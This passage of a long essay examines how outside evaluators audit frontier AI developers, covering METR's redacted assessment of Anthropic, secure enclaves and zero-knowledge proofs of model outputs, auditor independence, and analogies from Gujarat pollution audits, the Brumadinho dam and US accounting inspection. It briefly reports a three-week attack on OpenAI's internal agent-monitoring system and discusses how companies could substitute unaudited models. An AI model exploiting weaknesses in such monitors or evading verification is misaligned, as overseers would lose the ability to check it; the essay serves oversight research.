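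Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and that METR published neither its prompts nor its code when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. She thought METR's report was detailed enough for a careful reader to interpret it about as well as she could. The Anthropic assessment falls well short of this standard. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

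METR's conclusion is still useful without all the evidence behind it. Before November, the public had Anthropic's statement that the acceleration was below 2. It now has an estimate from people who saw the internal data, a stated range and a list of what is missing. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions, but he gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if the alternative was no report. That view is reasonable for a voluntary arrangement, because a company that feared full publication could have refused the investigation. The same reasoning would be a poor basis for a legal duty to undergo audits, because the company could no longer refuse.

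### Who decides what stays secret

Anthropic decided what to cut from METR's report, but it has less control in court. In January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on what could stay secret in a copyright suit that authors had brought against the company. In its *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the court recalled that "an epidemic of oversealing plagued both sides" early in the case. The district judge had denied every pending request to keep material secret, then given the parties a second chance to narrow their redactions to the essentials. The order considered only the narrower versions and refused everything it did not approve. Both sides had evidently asked for more secrecy than they needed, and they cut back when the judge insisted.

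No judge reviewed the redactions in METR's report. METR could report that they mattered, but it had no one to appeal to. A neutral reviewer might well have upheld most of them, but experience in court suggests that companies will redact too much when no one checks their redactions, even if their reasons are partly sound.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide it or the omitted information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

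Byrne (2026) narrowed his request the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee that has to scrutinise AI. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that a reason not to publish evidence is not automatically a reason to withhold it from a confidential reader, and confidential disclosure would leave any trade secret legally intact. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians' offices are harder to secure than its own. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have little power to enforce a demand against a company based abroad. The US Congress has more power to do so, and Mowshowitz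 supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Either body would then need its own specialists, because even METR and Anthropic, which had all the evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

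## Ways to examine confidential evidence without releasing it

Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for a confidential copy of METR's report. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who try to break into a company's computers at its request.

### Confidential readers

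The simplest arrangement is a reading room. The auditor visits the company's office, reads the material on the company's equipment and leaves without a copy. She can't run her own software on the material unless the company installs it, and she has to write her report from notes that the company may want to inspect.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should read the most sensitive items, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Suppose two members of a team of ten read the details of a training run. They can tell the other eight whether the details support a finding, but not why, so the others can't catch their mistakes. It would help if the two wrote down their conclusions separately before comparing them. The team could then report any disagreement without revealing the details.

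Auditors can also write different versions of a report for different readers. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, is already shared this way. The public version is redacted, and the full one goes to the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which elects most of the board) and every full-time employee. Because so many people can already read the full version, Anthropic would struggle to argue that showing it to a few cleared officials would add much risk, though it could make that argument more plausibly about training data. A regulator could also compare reports from several companies, which a board can't do.

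Public readers depend on what auditors are allowed to tell them about redacted material. Auditors can state whether each conclusion relies on it, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions. They should secure the right to do so in the contract, before they find anything embarrassing. Readers still have to trust an auditor who says the redactions didn't affect her conclusions. Two technical methods replace part of that trust with hardware or mathematics.

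### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit for two parties who don't trust each other. The company won't hand over its model, and the auditor won't reveal her test questions, in case the company trains the model on them. The audit has five steps:

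1. The enclave starts up from published software and creates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file for the enclave, but only the secret key, which never leaves it, can decrypt that file.
2. The processor measures the software in the enclave and signs the measurement and the public key with a key that its manufacturer built in. The company and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurement with the published software. This step is called remote attestation.
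3. The company encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with her test program and questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single result, such as the share of harmful answers.
5. The processor signs a statement that links this result to a hash of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. The company can later run the model for its customers in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match that of the audited model. Each customer gets a signed statement with the model's answer. This would prevent a company from testing one model and releasing another, as Meta did on the LMArena leaderboard.

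Schnabl and colleagues tried this in Amazon's enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU, the chip that normally runs such models. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for most of the rest. The GPU was also about 110 times faster. They expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves, but in 2025 such a system couldn't split a model across several GPUs, which the largest models require.

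The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version. This version answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A company can compress a model inside an enclave and get a signed statement that the compressed version came from the original. But the two may still behave differently, so a safety result for one may not hold for the other.

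When an audit runs inside a secure enclave, everyone involved must trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. The parties can repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let readers choose which signature to believe, but then breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to leak the model. A dishonest auditor could also write a test that hides pieces of the model in its output. Limiting the output to a single score leaves little room for that, but an honest auditor then learns little from the test.

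At least one frontier developer is working on similar technology for its own service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for keeping data encrypted except inside servers that can be verified as trustworthy.

### A zero-knowledge proof, worked by hand

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a result about confidential data without anyone having to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a number or string that fixes its data without revealing them. It later publishes the result and a proof that a stated computation on the committed data produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data.

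Suppose a company has labelled three conversations, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It wants to prove that two were harmful without revealing which. For each label m it picks a random secret number r, called a mask, and publishes

C = 2^m × 3^r mod 23

where "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23.

| Conversation | Secret label m | Secret mask r | 2^m × 3^r | Published commitment C |
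|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 54 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 243 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The company announces that the labels add up to 2 and the masks to 9. The auditor multiplies the three commitments (8 × 13 × 6 = 624) and gets a remainder of 3. She then puts the announced totals into the formula and gets 2² × 3⁹ = 78,732, which also leaves a remainder of 3. The remainders match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. If the company had announced one harmful conversation and the same mask total, the formula would have given a remainder of 13 and she would have rejected the claim. She still can't tell which two conversations were harmful, because every arrangement with two harmful conversations fits the published numbers for some choice of masks with the right total.

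With numbers this small, the company could cheat by announcing a label total of 1 and a mask total of 5, which also gives 3. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a false pair. They also need a proof that every label is 0 or 1. Otherwise the company could add an invented fourth conversation with the label −1 to cancel out a harmful one.

An AI model performs billions of multiplications and roundings, and the proof has to cover every one. Proof systems turn each step into equations between whole numbers. To prove that a ÷ c rounds to b, for example, the company can prove that

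2a + c = 2cb + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c

For example, 17 ÷ 5 rounds to 3 because 2 × 17 + 5 = 2 × 5 × 3 + 9, and the remainder, 9, is less than 2 × 5. The software then combines the equations into polynomials and checks them at random points, where a false equation would almost certainly fail.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system tested on image classifiers and a small film recommender. A company commits cryptographically to its training data and its model's weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. The auditor sends a question as a program. The company runs the program on the committed data and weights, then publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly.

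The cost of an audit depended on the question. To test for hidden censorship, an auditor can estimate where an item ranks among the recommender's suggestions. This cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 per cent and $10.59 for one within 1 per cent. Comparing a classifier's 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's picture cost $108. The most expensive audit trained the recommender twice to see what a change would do, and cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare that figure with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for its financial audit. The comparison favours ZkAudit, because a financial audit covers a whole company's accounts and the $8,456 audit answers one question about a small model. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data, since a proof of honest training on bad data is still valid.

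### Proofs for large language models

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) described zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which proves that a committed model produced a given reply. Researchers from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare built FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

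Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports how FlashProve performs. The company spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, which covers about 16 million requests. One H100, a high-end GPU, can then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the maximum, is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Proving used about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

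The computing time would be manageable for an audit. At that speed, one GPU could prove 10,000 requests of maximum length in 26 hours. An auditor needs 3 million tests without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million, and 100 GPUs could prove that many in a little over three days.

Proving every reply would be far too expensive, but checking a random sample might be enough. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve proves requests in batches after the fact, so a customer could in principle pick replies at random once they have arrived. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of replies, 300 such checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to the company's GPU time. Razzaq also reports Anthropic's suggestion that a regulator could use the system to make sure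 companies serve only approved models.

FlashProve proves less than its description may suggest. Solberg (2026), whose paper *Sable* presents a competing system, explains that by default a proof covers only one token and shows that it was the model's most likely choice given the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that chatbots normally use to choose their words. If a company cuts a reply short, the proof treats it as a shorter reply. The 1,024-token limit also excludes the long tasks that worry auditors most, such as the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models worked for more than a day.

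Ordinary GPU arithmetic also makes proofs difficult, because its rounding can vary with how the company groups requests, and one changed token can change everything after it. A proof needs exact numbers, so FlashProve runs a whole-number version of the model. On two sets of text, this version's most likely next token differed from the normal model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. Unless the company also serves the whole-number version to its customers, the auditor has tested a slightly different model from the one they use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that would leave a company's normal arithmetic and sampling unchanged.

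Solberg's system, Sable, covers whole replies, including the sampling, and texts of up to 16,384 tokens. On models with about 30 billion parameters, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg intends the system for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

The proof software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's guarantees in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

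Anthropic has a simpler check running on its own service. It reported in its roadmap in October 2026 that a prototype verifies that outputs come from a specific set of weights, and that the company now signs all its internal token traffic. This has caught one harmless glitch. Anthropic has renamed the project "inference verification" because it can protect the traffic in several ways and may not need full proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that developers have their own reason to build such checks, which can reveal tampering by insiders. But Anthropic's roadmap doesn't include a way for outsiders to run the check.

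*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose readers trust only cryptography and want evidence they can recheck later. It recommends proofs of only a sample for a continuous stream of requests, and enclaves where everyone is willing to rely on the hardware.

### Trials with real companies

ZkAudit, Attestable Audits, FlashProve and Sable were all tested on public models or datasets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has come closer to auditing a company's confidential data. Under the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content online, outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. In this method, a researcher writes a program using made-up data with the same structure as the real data. The company reviews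 the program, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. This protects users, but the researcher must trust the company to supply the right data, and the company can refuse to answer a question.

OpenMined also tried enclaves with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, but the trial used a small public model in place of Claude. Schnabl and colleagues consider OpenMined's earlier work on evaluation in enclaves neither general nor reproducible enough.

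### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof can still be useless if the test it covers is poorly chosen. Suppose an auditor asks how many of 10,000 replies contain any of 50 forbidden phrases, and the company proves that none do. The model may still have explained how to make a nerve agent without using any of those phrases. The proof guarantees only that the scoring program ran as written, including any mistakes in it. Outsiders could find those mistakes if the auditor published the program, but the company could then train its model to pass.

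The model a company has committed to may also not be the one it uses. Tang (2026) argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that, under current safety testing, outsiders can't confirm that the tested system is the one they are using or that the test transcript is complete. Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, found while helping SpaceXAI publish its "For You" recommendation engine that releasing the weights alone wouldn't even establish which system the company had released. Proofs for randomly chosen real replies would guard against substituted weights, but they wouldn't cover the filters around the model or another model that the company uses internally and has never committed to.

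Missing data are harder to detect. In the worked example, the company could have dropped a fourth, harmful conversation before it published anything, and every check would still have succeeded. If it had to publish a commitment to its logs every hour, it could not remove a conversation afterwards without leaving a mismatch, but it could still fail to log one. Customers could keep receipts and check that the log includes their conversations, but nobody holds a receipt for an internal test. Auditors would need the hardware checks of the highest AI Assurance Level to detect unlogged internal tests, and those checks are not ready.

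These methods suit a fixed measurement better than an open-ended investigation, in which each question depends on earlier answers. METR learned about Anthropic's research partly from interviews, which nobody can conduct inside an enclave. Anthropic could have published a cryptographic commitment to its unreleased models' benchmark scores and proved that METR had correctly calculated the rate of progress from them. Readers could then have checked the arithmetic without seeing the scores, but the proof would not have settled how to interpret the rest of the redacted evidence.

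A series of questions can also reveal what the method is meant to hide. An auditor who asks how many members of a team of 12 opposed a release, and then asks again with one person left out, learns that person's opinion. Someone therefore has to review the questions together. If the company does this, it can block awkward questions, so a regulator or another neutral party would be a better choice.

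Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. Inside an enclave, an AI system could read everything and follow leads without a person seeing the records. But the auditor could not find out what the system had overlooked.

For now, auditors would do better to have a few cleared staff read a sample of records on site and work out which patterns to look for. The company could then use cryptographic proofs to show how often those patterns occur in the whole committed archive.

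## How payment and dependence affect what auditors report

An auditor who has seen all the evidence may still leave the worst of it out of her report. In most audits the auditee chooses and pays the auditor and can hire someone else next year, so she may lose the client if her report is unfavourable.

Suppose a client is worth $1 million in future profit to an auditor, and an unfavourable report would lower her chance of keeping the client by 40 percentage points. Reporting truthfully then costs her $400,000 on average. If there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will check her work and expose a false report, exposure must cost her more than $2 million (400,000 ÷ 0.2) for lying to leave her worse off on average. At a 5 per cent chance, it must cost her more than $8 million. Many auditors would tell the truth anyway, but readers can't tell which auditors those are.

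A company can also get a lenient report from an honest auditor. Suppose five honest auditors judge a borderline company independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of passing it. If the company can learn all five opinions before it hires one, there is an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one auditor would pass it.

Some AI evaluators take no fee from the developers they assess but still depend on them for access. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten working days of access to the model. Developers can also withhold access, as Anthropic did with the UK AI Security Institute for the same model. An evaluator that loses access can no longer study the developer's models and may lose its donors' interest, so the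 need for access can influence its reports much as a fee would.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict because audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a false report could lose a firm its certificate.

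The plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution board. It covered all 473 audit-eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system and left 240 in the usual one.

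| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | An independent team repeats 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

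Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the checking teams to a sample of plants in the usual system, to compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. Under the usual system, 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance were 80 per cent less common, at about 6 per cent of readings.

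These figures are shares of all readings, including those from plants that met the limit, so the share of violations that auditors missed was higher. If the true level was above the limit for half of all readings, auditors missed 58 per cent of violations under the usual system and 12 per cent under the reformed one.

Average emissions from plants in the reformed group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. More honest reports would probably have changed little if nobody had acted on them. No AI company faces a comparable penalty under the White House accord.

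In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These same firms reported more truthfully under the reformed system, so better auditors do not explain the result.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each supports the others. If nobody checked the readings, plants could still bribe auditors despite a higher fee, and checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and threatened to decertify dishonest auditors, but neither rule had prevented widespread false reporting.

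Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other industries, but they cite a similar pattern in finance. A study compared ratings of the same companies from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### The Brumadinho dam

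On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, killing at least 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. A few months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable.

A TÜV SÜD engineer wrote in a May 2018 email that he expected the dam to fall short of the required safety margin and Vale to press the firm to sign anyway. The email became public after the collapse. He later told police he had felt that the firm risked losing the contract. If his account is right, TÜV SÜD faced the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat, with far more at stake.

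The courts have not yet settled who is responsible. In Munich, about 1,500 survivors, relatives and affected municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million (Knauth, 2026, *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*). They argue that if the firm had refused to certify the dam, the authorities would have evacuated communities and miners would have stayed away. Their lawyer says that Brazilian staff took their doubts to a German engineer, and that the decision to certify the dam followed immediately. On 2 December 2026 the first witness, a Brazilian engineer, told the court that staff had regarded the German engineer as something like a superior, which bears on whether the parent company is liable. TÜV SÜD has denied liability and maintains that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time.

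The criminal cases are also unfinished. Munich prosecutors have investigated a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide but have not brought charges, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported a criminal complaint. The time limit for bringing charges expires in January 2029. In Brazil, the criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in February 2026.

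Legal liability is meant to make false reports expensive for auditors, but slow courts weaken that deterrent. Almost eight years after the Brumadinho dam collapse, the Munich court still hasn't decided whether TÜV SÜD must pay anything. An auditor who weighs a fee this year against a judgment that may come in a decade, if at all, has much less reason to refuse to sign than the size of the claim suggests.

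### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators such as METR in AI companies, citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

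SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

The financial links are less direct. METR accepts free use of developers' models. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, according to SE Gyges, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving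 had funded. SE Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits having no proof.

SE Gyges is right that revocable access is a problem, however honest METR's staff are. The suspicion about the RAND grant adds little without evidence. METR's size matters if it is supposed to verify everything Anthropic does, but less for a narrow question, such as how much AI has sped up the company's research.

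METR's supporters can point out that it takes no cash from the companies it assesses and that Anthropic can't veto its reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). It has also published findings that companies would probably have preferred to keep quiet. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In November it said that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence.

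This record is evidence against the claim that METR is no check at all. But readers can't tell from it whether METR softened anything, because they see only the published criticism. METR's terms also vary. For its summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's safety report. METR discloses this at the top of the page. Such a summary deserves less weight than a report the company cannot edit.

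METR once declined the role that Amodei gives it in his comparison. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR's priority at the time was to develop the science of evaluation.

### Evaluators who share an office with the company

Embedding evaluators in a company gives them better access to evidence but also brings them closer to the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, said that auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks might soon find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

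Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their Gujarat experiment suggests that better incentives can overcome at least some of that bias. But this offers little reassurance about METR's embedded staff, who share an office with Anthropic's, because the Gujarat auditors visited each plant for about three days a year.

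Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, so keeping them out of the building would solve one of the problems he raises but worsen the other. Rotation is a better answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors, who work at power stations, after at most seven years. AI evaluators would need much shorter postings, perhaps six months, because friendships form in less than seven years. Colleagues outside the company could also review the evaluator's evidence and write the conclusions.

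### Testing the independence standards

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, an unpaid nonprofit, meets the equity condition if its staff hold no shares, but a team that relies on Anthropic's offices, equipment and models depends on it operationally in the ordinary sense.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company it has also chosen as an embedded evaluator, is harder to reconcile with this standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluations. The fees may not matter much to a company as large as Accenture, but they could matter a good deal to Faculty, the specialist unit that will lead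 the work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has had a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, so an alarming report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for being open about the problem, but that doesn't change what Accenture stands to lose.

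The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has published AEF-1, its own set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not about whether they did so recently or hope to do so soon. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed this, but could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about current employment.

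AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Nothing indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

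An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines where evaluators get their money. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement among oil or tobacco companies, and applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

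Many outsiders would probably suspect donors of biasing evaluators' reports, but the bias could run in either direction. A donor with a stake in Anthropic gains from a reassuring report, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe may prefer an alarming one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics attack evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has made preventing such catastrophes one of its main causes. Because of these ties, readers need a way to check the evaluators' work, but they can't tell from the ties alone which way to correct for bias.

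The White House accord sets no independence standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how evaluators should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the gap she identifies is real. Her proposed remedies, which include disclosure, minimum qualifications and independent quality review, would still let the auditee choose and pay its auditor.

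### Who should choose and pay

A neutral body could assign auditors to AI companies and pay them from a pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Each developer would contribute according to its size and have no say in which auditor it was assigned. The cost should not be an obstacle, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more, which comes to at least $6 million a year for all six companies in the accord. The pool could also pay for the computing time that evaluators now accept as a gift.

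Finding enough auditors would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and some would have to be excluded because of their investors or other work. Random assignment could also send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's cybersecurity. The body could instead draw from a short list of qualified auditors for each task, as long as the company didn't write the list.

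Assigning auditors through a pool would not solve the problem of access, because a company that can't choose its auditor may still refuse her access. Guaranteeing access requires a legal duty to admit her, or at least a fixed-term contract that the company can't end early because it dislikes a finding.

### Cooling-off periods

Companies can also reward auditors with jobs, and cooling-off periods address this. US law bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The scientific journal PNAS treats a competing interest as relevant for 48 months.

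A four-year ban on assessing a former employer would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, since few others have worked on them. A one-year ban would be a reasonable compromise if evaluators disclosed older ties, and former employees could still assess other companies. Job talks with the auditee during an assessment are harder to excuse, because an evaluator who wants to work there can leave the team before negotiating. The team would lose one person, but this would protect the assessment's credibility.

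### Inspecting the auditors

The United States began inspecting the auditors of listed companies after the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which examines a selection of audits and can fine or bar the firms that conducted them. Companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee. But under the law, companies still paid their own auditors, through a committee of outside directors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but that this requirement was not adopted.

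Two decades of PCAOB inspections have not made adequate audits routine. In 34 per cent of the audits they examined in 2021, inspectors judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support her opinion. The share rose to 46 per cent in 2023 and fell to 39 per cent in 2024, when it was 20 per cent for the four largest firms. These figures overstate the problem across the market, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion.

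Better evidence that inspection improves audits comes from the refusal of some countries to let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect auditors there. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its internal controls.

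The Gujarat reform combined new payment terms with checks, and false reports fell by 80 per cent. Inadequate audits remain common in the United States despite inspection, but the two systems measured different failures, so the comparison doesn't show that changing who pays works better than inspection. A regulator for AI audits would do best to change who pays and also inspect the audits.

An AI audit is easier to check than a pollution audit in one respect, because a second team can run the same tests on the same saved version of a model, while a plant's emissions may change between visits. There are also only a few frontier developers, so inspectors could check every audit instead of one in five. In the earlier example, if exposure were certain, it would need to cost the auditor only a little more than $400,000 to make lying unprofitable.

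But much of an AI audit is judgement, which can't be checked against a true reading. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could help, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have researchers train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and include it among the real models given to the auditor. The regulator could then use the share of planted flaws she missed to estimate how often she misses flaws, at least of that kind, and pay her according to her accuracy.

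Inspectors need protection from the same pressures as auditors. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked PCAOB inspection plans. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG helped it learn which of its audits would be inspected, and KPMG staff then revised their work on some of those audits. Inspectors of AI audits would be at least as attractive as recruits, both to audit firms and to the developers those firms assess.

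## How a passed audit can create false assurance

False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that exceeds what the audit evidence supports. An auditor can create it without writing anything untrue. Readers may misunderstand what the auditor set out to do, or see only the audits that went well. They may also act on their confidence in ways that do more harm than the audit prevented.

### What readers expect and what auditors promise

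Accounting researchers use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. The American lawyer Carl Liggio introduced the term in 1974. Fraud is the usual example. Many people assume that auditors will find it, but an auditor promises only reasonable assurance.

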